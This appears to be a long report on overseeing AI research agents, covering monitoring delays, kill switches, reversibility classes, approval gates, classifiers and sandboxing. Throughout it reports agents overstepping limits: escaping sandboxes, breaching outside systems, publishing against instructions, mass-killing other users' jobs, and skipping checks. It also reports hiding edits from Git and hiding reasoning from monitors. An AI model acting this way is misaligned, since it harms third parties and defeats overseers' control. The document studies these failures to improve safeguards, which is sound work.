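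Coverage matters at least as much as speed. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were off in July during the evaluations where the Hugging Face incident began. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company was monitoring its frontier models in all internal deployments that use tools, and no longer thought it should rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models.

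OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour of the July agents to its improved system. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped. In the real incident, more than 30 hours then passed before they breached Hugging Face's systems. A latency of an hour would have been short enough in this case because the agents took more than a day to do the worst of the damage. However, the test is weaker evidence than it looks because OpenAI was testing its own system, after the event, on an incident that had shaped the system's design.

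### Stopping a run and correcting a model

OpenAI's 30 minutes and Christiano's k are both delays between an act and a response. OpenAI's alert lets somebody stop one run, while Christiano's k ends when developers have retrained the model on what it did so that it acts differently next time. A team could stop every bad run within the hour and still face the same bad behaviour the next morning, because stopping a run doesn't change the model.

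OpenAI deliberately keeps its misalignment monitors from affecting training rewards. If a training example sets off a monitor, NDTV Profit explains, the company keeps the example in the training data with its reward unchanged. A model that earned a high score by misbehaving will therefore have the misbehaviour reinforced. But a model penalised whenever its written reasoning gives it away may learn to hide the reasoning and continue misbehaving, which OpenAI says it has seen agents do. So the company uses the alerts to investigate and intervene, and corrects the model by other means, such as better scoring of unsafe behaviour during training. Christiano's argument assumes that what the overseer learns goes back into training, but OpenAI's experience suggests that doing this carelessly can make later misconduct harder to see.

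OpenAI's response to the long-running model's failures, described earlier, plainly took longer than 30 minutes. It paused internal access to the model and turned the incidents into new tests. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as sessions grew longer, and trained for that ability. OpenAI reports that better results on tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use. These steps are much closer to Christiano's kind of correction than an alert is.

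Stopping a run can take much longer than detecting a problem with it. When the agent reached the outside chatbot in September, the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the run went on for about two and a half hours before somebody shut it down by hand. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes the company's explanation that the failure of the automatic stop led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", a question the August rules were meant to settle in advance.

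In November OpenAI announced a system called Control Room to shorten those steps. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Every research job gets an identity number, and the software that runs the models checks with Control Room whether the job may continue before generating anything for it. Within 35 seconds of a person or monitoring program ordering a stop, the job can no longer get output from any model. If Control Room breaks down, every job loses access. OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the models because research code is scattered across many teams and changes too often to rely on.

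The 35 seconds cover only the part of the delay after somebody has decided to intervene, and only the job's access to the model. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the underlying process may keep running after that access is cut. On the invented cluster, a cleanup script that the agent had already started would go on deleting files after the agent stopped. CIOL adds that OpenAI has published no independent test results, and no figures for how often it has used the system or how many false alarms have stopped a job.

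We can use the Harvard agents' median pace to estimate roughly how many more actions an agent takes during these delays, though OpenAI's agents may work at quite a different pace.

| Interval | Length | Commands from one agent in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Control Room's stop taking hold | 35 seconds at most | 2 |
| Alert target in the August rules | 30 minutes | 106 |
| Alert, then the full time allowed to rule out a false alarm | 60 minutes | 212 |
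| Manual stop of the September run | About 2.5 hours | 530 |

If each command could do at most $10 of harm, an hour's delay in checking could cost the owner up to about $2,000. With a thousand agents working on the same flawed instruction, the loss could reach about $2 million.

### From single actions to whole sequences

Many safety controls for AI assistants handle one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user about sensitive ones. OpenAI found that these controls no longer worked well for a model that could pursue a goal for days. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction. The new one often kept trying, and over a long session it could learn what the approval system missed and work around it.

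OpenAI built a monitor that watches a session as it runs for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. It can interrupt a harmful sequence partway through, but it cannot undo steps that have already taken effect.

By October the company had built this approach into its wider system. An AI reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use at the end of each turn, both in frontier reinforcement learning and in internal use of Codex, the company's coding agent, according to NDTV Profit. It reads them again whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to save space, a useful time to check because condensing is one way agents lose their instructions. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs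 what happened, and in sensitive work a further stage compares the conversation with network logs and other records that the agent did not write. Those records may contain traces of damage that the agent left out of its own report.

Since a single turn can last a long time, OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. The interval is a compromise because a reviewer who looks too early sees only a few innocent steps, but the sequence may finish before its purpose is obvious. Judging whole sequences can therefore catch some harm late, though it also catches harm that step-by-step checks miss.

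To test the first version of its session monitor, OpenAI reran a small set of real situations where the long-running model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. The comparison is only approximate because the model may not have misbehaved in the same way the second time.

"Low severity" seems a little too mild for one of the missed cases. The model had several stuck processes, and it issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out before it ran, so the harm was small, but the monitor had missed the step and only luck prevented the shutdown. An estimate of ρ should count what the command could have done.

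Whole-sequence monitoring also depends on how much the model reveals. OpenAI treats this as something to measure before it deploys a model. A model is easier to monitor if it writes out its intention to cheat. The company also accepts that its monitors may miss misbehaviour altogether. If they do, the review latency lasts until somebody else happens to notice.

### Pull request 287

OpenAI's long-running model went against instructions by entering the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest won by the entry that needs the fewest training steps. Each step adjusts the weights once, and the size of the adjustment depends on a setting called the learning rate, which engineers usually lower towards the end of training. OpenAI's model found a better way to lower it, called PowerCool, which led to a significant improvement.

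OpenAI had told the model to post only to Slack, but it got past its sandbox and published the method as pull request 287 on the contest's public page. Earlier models had hit the same obstacle and given up on the pull request.

OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but six successive world-record submissions still cite it. They needed 3,030, 2,990, 2,930, 2,925, 2,900 and 2,890 steps. One of the six came from another AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was evaluating on the speedrun. Claude came across the pull request, built the discovery into its own entry and credited the source.

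Anyone who checked only the output would have been pleased, because the method worked, other people could test it by running it, and the records kept falling. The only fault was in the conduct. Because the publication was part of the result, OpenAI could not accept the result and reject the conduct. It could decline to use PowerCool itself, but the other contestants already knew about it.

In Christiano's terms, the stakes were probably low. PowerCool is a training trick for a small public contest, and OpenAI lost little beyond the choice of whether and when to announce it. OpenAI also learned something about its model from this small loss, which is how the low-stakes setting is supposed to work. But the loss was small because of what the model happened to publish. If the same model had posted an unreleased method worth millions, OpenAI could have closed the request just as quickly, and the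 method would already have been public. For publication, then, ρ depends on the most valuable secret the agent can reach, which may be very valuable inside a leading AI company.

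## What can be undone after an agent acts

The value of a late review depends heavily on what the reviewer can still repair. Nobody can make the other contestants forget PowerCool, but anyone who kept a copy of a deleted file can restore it.

There are two ways to repair an act. *Restoration* returns the affected state exactly to what it was before. *Compensation* is a further action that produces an acceptable state without restoring the old one. If a cleanup script deletes a dataset, copying it back from a backup is restoration. Downloading a newer edition is compensation, if the owner can work with it. An act is *irreversible* if neither is possible. One act can have several kinds of effects, so a team may recover its dataset exactly and still lose the weekend it spent searching for the data.

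### Three requirements for restoration

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, a preprint from November, sort agents' actions by how far somebody can undo them. They set three requirements for exact restoration:

1. Somebody recorded the earlier state in full, in a version history or in a copy made before the act.
2. The actor already has the authority to write that state back, without another person's help.
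3. No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An act can meet some of these conditions and fail others. On the invented cluster, a complete copy of the deleted dataset may be on a backup tape that only the storage team can read, so the agent that deleted it cannot restore it. Or a colleague's overnight job may have failed to find the dataset and used a smaller one, in which case the colleague's result will still be wrong after the files are restored on Monday.

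Often the record needed to undo an action is missing. The four research groups at Kyoto University, for example, had no backup to restore from. Saved copies also expire. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes software for running agents that saves a file's old contents before each write, so that a user can rewind the agent to an earlier turn. The copies last only until Git, the version-control program that stores them, clears out old data. OpenAI needed 54 days to identify its agent's intrusion into the Australian health portal. If an agent had damaged files instead of reading them, a team that kept backups for 30 days would have discovered the damage after the last good copy was deleted.

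An agent can also hide changes from the record a colleague would use to reverse them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company withheld from general release, describes an early version that found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, then made sure the changes would not appear in the Git history. Such concealment occurred in fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, and Anthropic found no clear case of it in the final version.

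### Restoring the old state can destroy newer work

Meeting the three requirements is still not enough if other people have kept working. Waghmare and Sufi edited small text files as an agent might, sometimes added a legitimate later edit, and then tried three ways of reversing the first edit. They tested each combination on four files and got the same outcome for all four.

| Method | Nobody edits afterwards | Later edit in another paragraph | Later edit on the same line |
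|---|---|---|---|
| Put back the whole saved file | Restores the file | Erases the later edit | Erases the later edit |
| Put it back only if nobody has changed the file since | Restores the file | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |
| Take out the agent's edit and keep everything else | Restores the file | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later one | Leaves the file alone |

Restoring the whole file erased the later edit in all eight trials that had one. These eight restorations were perfect by the usual standard, because each file returned to its state before the agent touched it. The more careful methods avoided the loss, partly because they sometimes made no change and left the problem to a person. The later edit was complete before the undo began in every trial, so the trials did not test what happens when two programs write to a file at the same time.

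Undoing an agent's action can remove work that someone else has added since. In Git, a commit is a saved set of changes, and the documented way to undo one is to move the branch back by one commit. When another contributor had added a commit in the meantime, that command took the contributor's commit off the branch and left the agent's in place. Checking that the newest commit was still the agent's own prevented this. In a database test, the agent created a table and somebody else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its earlier state and destroyed the new row.

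A useful test of an undo has to check that the mistake is gone and that later work has survived. This is another reason to review agents' changes quickly. An hour after an agent changes a shared file, there may be no later work that depends on the change, but a week later half the team may have built on it.

### Compensation and sagas

Database engineers studied how to undo changes long before there were AI agents. A *transaction* is a group of changes that a database carries out completely or not at all. To guarantee this, the database usually locks the affected records until the transaction ends, so anyone else who needs them has to wait. The wait hardly matters for a bank transfer that takes milliseconds, but a transaction that runs for hours can block a lot of other work.

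*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed breaking a long transaction into a series of short ones, T₁ to Tₙ, called a *saga*. Each takes effect and releases its records as soon as it finishes. The programmer also writes a compensating transaction for each step, C₁ for T₁ and so on. If the work fails after step *j*, the database runs the compensating transactions in reverse order, from Cⱼ back to C₁. A saga ends either with all its steps complete or with compensation for every step that took effect.

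Compensation undoes what a step did but does not necessarily restore the earlier state. Suppose a flight has 40 reservations. A saga books a seat, making 41, and then another customer books one, making 42. If the saga fails, the right compensation is to subtract one. Resetting the count to 40 would erase the other customer's reservation.

A research agent may be able to undo some of its actions but only correct others. Suppose an agent preparing an experiment reserves processors, copies a dataset into shared storage, raises the priority of its jobs, and announces the test to outside volunteers. It can release the processors, delete the copy, and lower the priority again unless somebody else has changed it, but it can't withdraw the announcement, only send a correction. The agent should therefore announce the test last, so that it has nothing to correct if the preparations fail.

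No general program can write these compensating steps, because someone who knows what the data is for has to decide what counts as a correction. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, a 1990 paper in database theory, describes a range from traditional undo to special-purpose steps that depend on the application.

Other people can also see and act on the state between a saga's step and its compensation. If the saga's reservation took the last seat on the flight, the airline may have turned a passenger away before the saga failed. Cancelling the reservation frees the seat, but that passenger may already have taken a train.

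For Waghmare and Sufi, any difference that remains after compensation must be limited and acceptable to the actor. That is too narrow for shared infrastructure, where it also matters whether the other people affected accept the difference. An agent that cancels a colleague's job and offers to resubmit it may think it has fixed the problem, but only the colleague knows whether the result will still arrive in time to be useful.

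### Holding messages until the work behind them is safe

Compensation works poorly once information has left the system. Engineers who design computers to survive crashes call a version of this the *output commit problem*. Machines that exchange messages while working on the same task prepare for crashes by saving their state from time to time, logging their messages, or doing both. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, divides these methods into checkpoint-based and log-based ones. A machine that crashes returns to its last saved state, and the others can return to a matching state if necessary.

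Restoring a system to an earlier state does not undo its effects on people outside it. A cash machine might pay a customer and crash before recording the withdrawal. It would restart with the old balance, but the customer would still have the money.

The solution is to hold an outgoing message until the system can recover the state that produced it. A US patent, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, describes an efficient way to do this. The machines process each other's messages without waiting for them to be logged, so internal work can continue at full speed. They also keep track of which messages led to which, and a message may leave the system only when everything that led to it is in stable storage, which survives a crash.

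A research agent without this protection might tell outside collaborators that a model's accuracy has risen to 71%, then crash before saving the measurement. When it repeats the test, it gets 68%, and the collaborators are left with a figure that nobody can trace to a saved measurement.

The software that Eisenach and colleagues built similarly stores its record of the agent's work before any effect that the record authorises can leave the process. A crash can still leave uncertainty, because sending an email and recording that it was sent are separate operations. If the computer fails between them, its records won't show whether the email went out, and sending it again may produce a duplicate. Either the receiving service must resolve the uncertainty, or the request must be harmless to repeat.

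Deliberately rewinding an agent can cause the same trouble. An agent restored to its state from Tuesday has no memory of the message it sent on Wednesday and may send it again. Waghmare and Sufi mention ACRFence, a system that keeps a list of irreversible effects to limit such repetitions.

Output commit ensures only that the sender can recover the work behind a message. The message may still be wrong, or one that nobody should have sent. An early version of Mythos Preview, while preparing code-related material for a colleague inside Anthropic, posted it on a public GitHub page against the colleague's wishes. Complete records of how the model produced the material would not have kept it private.

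### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi combine these ideas into five classes, R0 to R4, each with a suggested rule for how freely an agent may act. They rated software tools, not research activities, so the examples below apply their definitions to cases they did not consider.

| Class | Definition | Suggested rule | Research example | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The act changes nothing outside the agent | Act | Reading a log | The log is the same afterwards |
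| R1, restorable | The act meets the three requirements for restoration | Act, then notify | Editing a private branch | The repository keeps the old version, and nobody else has used the new one |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited, known cost | Ask, or use a budget agreed in advance | Restarting the agent's own job from a checkpoint | The job repeats the steps since the checkpoint, which costs a predictable amount of processor time |
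| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Stopping colleagues' jobs | The owners have to notice, decide what is still worth running and submit it again |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Never act alone | Publishing a result | Readers keep what they have learned |

An action belongs to the highest class that any of its effects falls into, so circumstances can raise its class. A private branch stops being an R1 case once a colleague copies it into other work. Restarting a job is R2 only if it doesn't overwrite newer checkpoints that somebody needs. Any action the system doesn't recognise counts as R4, which is cautious and will sometimes delay harmless work.

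Reading a log is R0, but it can make the agent's later actions more dangerous. If the log contains a password, a later web request could leak it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore track the whole session. Once the agent has read any data, they treat every action that could send data out as R4 unless its destination is on an approved list.

The classes don't measure severity, and Waghmare and Sufi don't offer them as a substitute for judging it. Stopping a colleague's five-minute test is R3, but wasting a month of the agent's own team's processor time may be only R2, if the team knows the cost and can buy more. An agent's permissions should reflect both the chance of repair and the size of the harm (Christiano's ρ).

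### How well the classes have held up

The largest collection of ratings covers 536 tools on 20 servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI agents to other software. The draft ratings put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2 and 115 in R4. More than half of the 203 tools that change anything were rated irreversible. A tool's base rating reflects the broadest effect it can have, so these proportions don't describe what agents usually do with the tools.

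The protocol has its own labels that let a server mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but it has none for compensable actions. Waghmare and Sufi could compare the two systems on 481 tools and found that 118 were classified differently. For 61 of those, the difference would have changed whether the agent had to ask permission.

The ratings are uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi drafted them with AI assistance, and Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150. He rated 148, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches, and agreed with the draft on 75. He moved 67 tools to a higher class and 6 to a lower one. Agreement was lowest in the restorable class, where he agreed with the draft on one of 31 tools and moved the other 30 up. Some of the disagreement was over how many side effects to count, such as automatic notifications. A single reviewer who is also an author can't settle which ratings are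 right, but the result is a reason to be wary when a tool's actions are described as easy to undo.

Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counted the moments at which different rules would have asked for approval. The runs came from two public test suites. One simulates customer service, and the other includes runs with malicious instructions planted in material the agent reads. The attack succeeded in 47 of the 949 runs with planted instructions, and Waghmare and Sufi could connect 29 of these to a particular action.

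| Rule | Harmful actions it would have held for approval (of 29) | Approval points in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only before severe actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before anything that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| R0–R4 with session tracking | 29 | 1,904 |
| R0–R4 with session tracking, and copies of files saved first | 29 | 1,903 |

R0–R4 with session tracking caught 11 more harmful actions than asking before every write, while adding only nine approval points. All 11 depended on treating a web page fetch as a possible leak. When Waghmare and Sufi counted fetches as ordinary reads, the total fell to 18, the same as asking before every write. The gain therefore came from recognising that an apparently harmless read can disclose information, not from better knowledge of what people can undo.

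Saving copies of files before editing them made almost no difference to the approval points in the harmless runs. A copy can turn a file edit into an R1 action that needs no approval, but only one edit in those 1,209 runs qualified. Customer-service agents mostly change bookings and accounts. Coding agents routinely edit files, so they might benefit much more, but the replay did not include coding work.

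Nobody has tested the classes in live use. In the replay, a request for approval didn't interrupt the agent, so we can't know what it would have done next, or whether a busy person would have approved the harmful action anyway. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that they have not shown a reduction in real harm. Their recovery tests are small but more persuasive, because in those they ran the undo commands and checked the results.

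### Two accidents on shared computers

An Anthropic researcher asked an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to end one evaluation that was no longer producing useful results. The model ended every similar evaluation on the shared server, including those of all other users, despite specific warnings to be careful about this.

Anthropic describes the jobs as costly but does not put a figure on the damage. Suppose the model stopped 40 evaluations, each of which had used eight processors for ten hours. Repeating them from the beginning would take 3,200 processor-hours. If each evaluation had saved its answers as it ran, which takes a few lines of code, the researchers could resume where they had stopped, and might lose an afternoon to restarting the 40 jobs instead of several days to repeating them.

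The OpenAI case is the shutdown command mentioned earlier, which timed out and so left nothing to repair. The model entered `kill -9 -1` after several file searches got stuck. The `-1` targets every process the user has permission to stop, and the `-9` ends each one immediately, without letting it save its work.

If it had worked, the loss would have depended on what else was running on the machine, which OpenAI does not say. Losing stuck searches would not have mattered. A training run would have had to restart from its last checkpoint and repeat the steps since then. A program recording how a live service behaved that morning would have permanently lost any data it had not yet saved, because running it again could not reproduce that morning's behavior.

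That last case shows why lost time and deleted state need different protection. Nobody can restore lost time, but more processor time can usually make up for it, because one hour on a processor is much like another. The loss is also limited, since a stopped job can't waste more computing than it has already used. The loss from deleted state is harder to predict. With a good copy, the owner can restore the state exactly, perhaps in minutes. Without one, the owner may be able to recreate it by repeating the work, but not if it recorded something that won't happen again.

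Saving a job's state regularly limits how much work is lost when an agent stops it. A job that saves every hour loses at most an hour's work, as long as the agent can't also delete the saved copies. This condition is easy to overlook because an agent that manages jobs often has permission to clean up their files.

Anthropic found other hard-to-reverse actions in records of its own coding sessions, and the means of repair varied a good deal:

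- *Overwriting another developer's branch.* The developer may still have the old version on a laptop and can put it back, although the agent can't.
- *Altering a live database when somebody had only asked for a diagnosis.* A backup brings back the old entries, but restoring all of it would erase whatever customers have entered since.
- *Posting private credentials in public.* The owner can replace a password in minutes and so prevent further use, but anyone who has already used it keeps what they took.

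Anthropic judged the final version of Mythos Preview greatly improved, but still urged outside users not to use it where reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse.

### How rarely agents can roll back

Most published work on agents pays little attention to repair. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep information from one session to the next. Much more of this research concerns how agents collect and retrieve information than how anyone corrects or removes it, and the paper calls rollback the rarest capability. The survey did not try to cover every published system, but Shi and DiFranzo's audit found a similar gap. Only 2 of the 63 public documents they examined made it clear how to recover from an agent's action.

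Ding and colleagues use "rollback" to mean more than restoring a file. An agent that remembers earlier sessions may act on the same faulty memory again, so a full repair must also correct that memory and the decisions based on it. Suppose the agent on the invented cluster has noted that old datasets in temporary storage are safe to delete. On Monday the administrator restores the reference dataset from a backup but doesn't know about the note. The restored files keep their original dates, so the agent's next cleanup deletes them again.

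## Approval before the act and containment while it runs

On the invented cluster, the agent will delete the restored dataset again unless something stops it. An *approval gate* would hold the deletion until a person or an automated check approves it. *Containment* would let the agent act but limit what it can reach, for example with a sandbox or an isolated network. Both work before an effect spreads, and both depend on conditions that are easy to overlook.

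### What makes an approval valid

An approval is valid only if:

- the proposal determines the effect,
- the reviewer understands that effect,
- nothing relevant changes between the check and the execution, and
- the execution matches the proposal.

Any of these can fail while the other three hold.

*The proposal does not specify the effect.* Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases adapted from an internal log of mistakes by coding agents. In one, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent looked through the cluster's jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had authorised a cancellation but had not specified which job, so the agent could have picked somebody else's. A request that gave the job's number and owner would have identified the right one.

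*The reviewer misunderstands the effect.* Anthropic also mentions agents that mistake a shared resource for a test one. Suppose such an agent asks to delete "the test volume" and gives its exact identifier. The request specifies exactly what will be deleted, but a reviewer who trusts the label will approve deleting storage that six colleagues use. Because the agent's description contains the mistake, the reviewer needs to see the cluster's own records of who uses the volume.

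*Conditions can change after the check.* Suppose a colleague's training job has been idle for three weeks. On Tuesday afternoon an agent asks to delete the job and its checkpoints. The administrator confirms that the job is idle, hears nothing from its owner, and approves the deletion for midnight, when the storage system is quiet. At six that evening the owner returns from leave and resumes the job. The approval still stands, so at midnight the agent deletes the job while it is running.

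The cluster's software could have prevented the loss by tying the approval to the state the administrator saw. It would delete the job only if the job was still idle and its files were unchanged, and otherwise send the request back. It would also have to lock the job during this check to prevent a last-second change. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a modest version of this protection. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that its automated check receives the current state of a repository before allowing or blocking a command that could discard unsaved work.

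*The execution departs from the proposal.* In another case from Anthropic's log, an agent's software deployment failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. Anyone who approved the original command would have approved a deployment that included the check. A person could easily miss the one added option, but a simple program can compare the two commands and require a new approval for any difference.

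### Magentic-UI's action guard

A working system has to decide which actions to hold for approval. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype whose agents browse the web, write and run code, and handle files for a user. Before the agents start, the system writes a plan in ordinary language, which the user can edit and must accept. If the plan stops working, the system writes a new one and asks the user to accept it.

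During the work, an "action guard" deals with individual actions:

1. The developer labels each type of action in advance. Uploading a file is always irreversible, scrolling down a page never is, and clicking a button may be.
2. When an agent proposes an action, the guard looks up the label. It lets a scroll through immediately and stops an upload to ask the user.
3. If the label is "maybe", the guard passes the proposal to a separate language model, which judges whether this particular click needs approval.
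4. The user approves or rejects whatever the guard has held, and the agent carries out only what the user approves.

The "maybe" label is sensible because clicking a button could do anything from opening a menu to buying a plane ticket. It is also the weakest part of the design, since a click that the judging model wrongly approves goes through without the user seeing it. The guard's timing is better because it requests approval for one action just before the agent takes it, so little can change in between unless the user leaves the request open for a while.

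Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use the system for an hour each, with three tasks running at once, such as ordering a pizza and working out the price of aquarium passes. Six saw no need to approve putting an item in a shopping cart. Those who favored approvals wanted them before payments, emails and subscriptions. Three found it excessive to have to approve a revised plan after requesting the revision themselves. Four wanted to be able to tell the agent what to do instead, not just answer yes or no. Some also found that the agent ignored their changes to the plan, which is the fourth kind of failure above.

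A study of twelve people ordering pizza can't show how an administrator would treat requests from a research agent. But many of the participants' complaints were about approving actions they could easily undo.

### How often people simply accept

Much better data exists for coding agents. By default, Claude Code used to ask the user before running commands or changing files. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and in August 2026 it reported 97%.

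If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will accept 97, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To find out what happens when a request is harmful, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous ran if the tester accepted. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

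The low overall rate may exaggerate the problem. The testers were working in a practice environment on code that wasn't theirs, so a destructive command would not have harmed them. Anthropic also published the study to explain why it was replacing the requests with an automated check. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, because the stakes were equally low throughout. It could still partly reflect who remained, if the people who got through 50 requests had clicked through them fastest from the start.

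Outside the study, many users skip some or all permission requests. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python to run, which is close to allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

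### Fewer gates in better places

Critics of approval gates can fairly say that when requests are frequent, somebody is formally responsible for each action but nobody has really looked at it. The pace of research agents makes this worse. At the Harvard agents' median pace, a person who had to approve every command would reach the fiftieth request in about 14 minutes. After the fiftieth request, Anthropic's testers caught one in 20 dangerous commands.

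The usual reply is to reserve approval gates for effects that are hard to undo. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a three-stage gate. Fixed rules first block actions the agent must never take, then other rules let low-risk actions through, and a person reviews only what remains. Huang and Zhou sort actions by reversibility and by how much damage a mistake would do. Waghmare and Sufi's classes, R0 to R4, offer a more detailed rule for judging reversibility, though it did not reduce the number of requests in their replay.

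If only one command in 100 needed a person's approval, the fiftieth request would come after almost 24 hours of the agent's work. Claude Code's users also seem to think harder about larger questions, since they reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests for single commands. That comparison slightly overstates the difference in care, because people often reject plans for reasons of taste. Anthropic's study also compared people who had seen few requests with people who had seen many, and did not test whether the same people pay more attention when requests come less often. Still, requiring approval for a harmless act protects nobody, so the requirement can be dropped safely even if attention doesn't improve.

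A developer can also automate routine approval decisions. Claude Code's auto mode uses a *classifier*, a model that decides whether to allow or block each proposed action. The agent can read files and edit within the project without this check. For most other actions, a quick first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass reasons about the flagged actions. The classifier sees the user's requests and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic hides the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user.

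The classifier blocked 937 of the study's 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so having a typical tester review what the classifier let through would have raised the total to 943, too small a gain to justify the interruptions.

Anthropic had earlier tried the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and it missed about nine (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the code's history. Like "cancel my job", the request did not specify the exact effect.

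The classifier has also stopped accidents very similar to Mythos Preview's mass shutdown of evaluations. During a long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of programs that a cluster runs together) and prepared deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, and accepts that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for anyone who actually reads every request. This seems the right division of labour, because most people can read two requests an hour with care but few can read 200.

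### What a sealed environment restores

Approval works by stopping an act, so it can't help a team that needs to see what happens when the act goes ahead, but containment can. The main argument for containment is that an experiment run in a sealed environment reaches everyone outside only as a record to review.

When the agent runs its cleanup script in a sealed copy of the storage system, the run produces a log, a list of names and a figure for the space gained, which the administrator can study for a week. If the script deleted the wrong files, the team discards the copy and loses only some computing time. The three conditions that protected readers of the proof also hold here.

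Containment also makes it possible again to separate a model's conduct from its output. If OpenAI's long-running model had discovered PowerCool in an environment without access to GitHub, the company could have kept the method and treated the attempted pull request as misconduct.

Engineers have several ways to get part of this benefit. In a *dry run*, a program reports what it would do and changes nothing. The cleanup script, for example, would print the names of the files it would otherwise delete. A dry run takes little effort, but it won't show that Monday's jobs crash without those files. A *staging copy* is a duplicate of the live system, where the script can run in full and the jobs can crash harmlessly. Teams often combine these with a sandbox because each leaves gaps. For instance, a staging copy that still has the live system's email settings will send emails to real people.

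The claim about sealed environments makes five assumptions:

- *The boundary is closed.* No forgotten network connection, shared folder or working password leads out, and somebody has checked.
- *The boundary holds against the agent.* A capable agent may search for flaws that its developers don't know about. OpenAI's agents found one in July 2026.
- *Nothing inside matters to people outside.* An agent that handles real medical records in a sandbox, or takes processors away from colleagues' jobs, affects those people even if the boundary is perfect.
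- *Somebody reviews what comes out.* If a script goes straight from the sandbox into nightly use, the sandbox has only postponed its effects.
- *The inside is enough like the outside.* Otherwise the experiment may be safe but tell the team little. A script that behaves well on a thousand sample files may fail on a hundred million.

### Anthropic's cyber evaluations

Cybersecurity evaluations test these assumptions severely because the evaluators tell the model to attack something. In a capture-the-flag exercise, they hide secret information, the flag, on a fictional organisation's computers and ask the model to break in and find it. Anthropic runs these exercises without the cyber safeguards of its released models to find out what the model can do. It says this is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained.

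In 2026, some of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations ran on machines with a live internet connection, although the prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside partner that provided the environments. Neither company knew about the connection. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) added a fourth in September.

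| Model | What reached the outside world | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, one run | The model broke into a third party's system, changed its settings and read somebody's personal information | The model reached its usage limit |
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | It broke into a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | It recognised that the company was real, and no run stopped for that reason |
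| Claude Mythos 5, one run | It published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems ran, then used a security company's leaked credentials to enter its database | The session timed out |
| An internal research model, one run | It scanned about 9,000 outside targets and broke into one company's application | It concluded that the target was real and stopped |

In the Opus 4.6 case, the model had accidentally made its intended target unreachable, so it could no longer complete the exercise. CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* reports that it tried to quit eight times, but another misconfiguration prevented it. It looked for other ways to finish the task only after those attempts failed.

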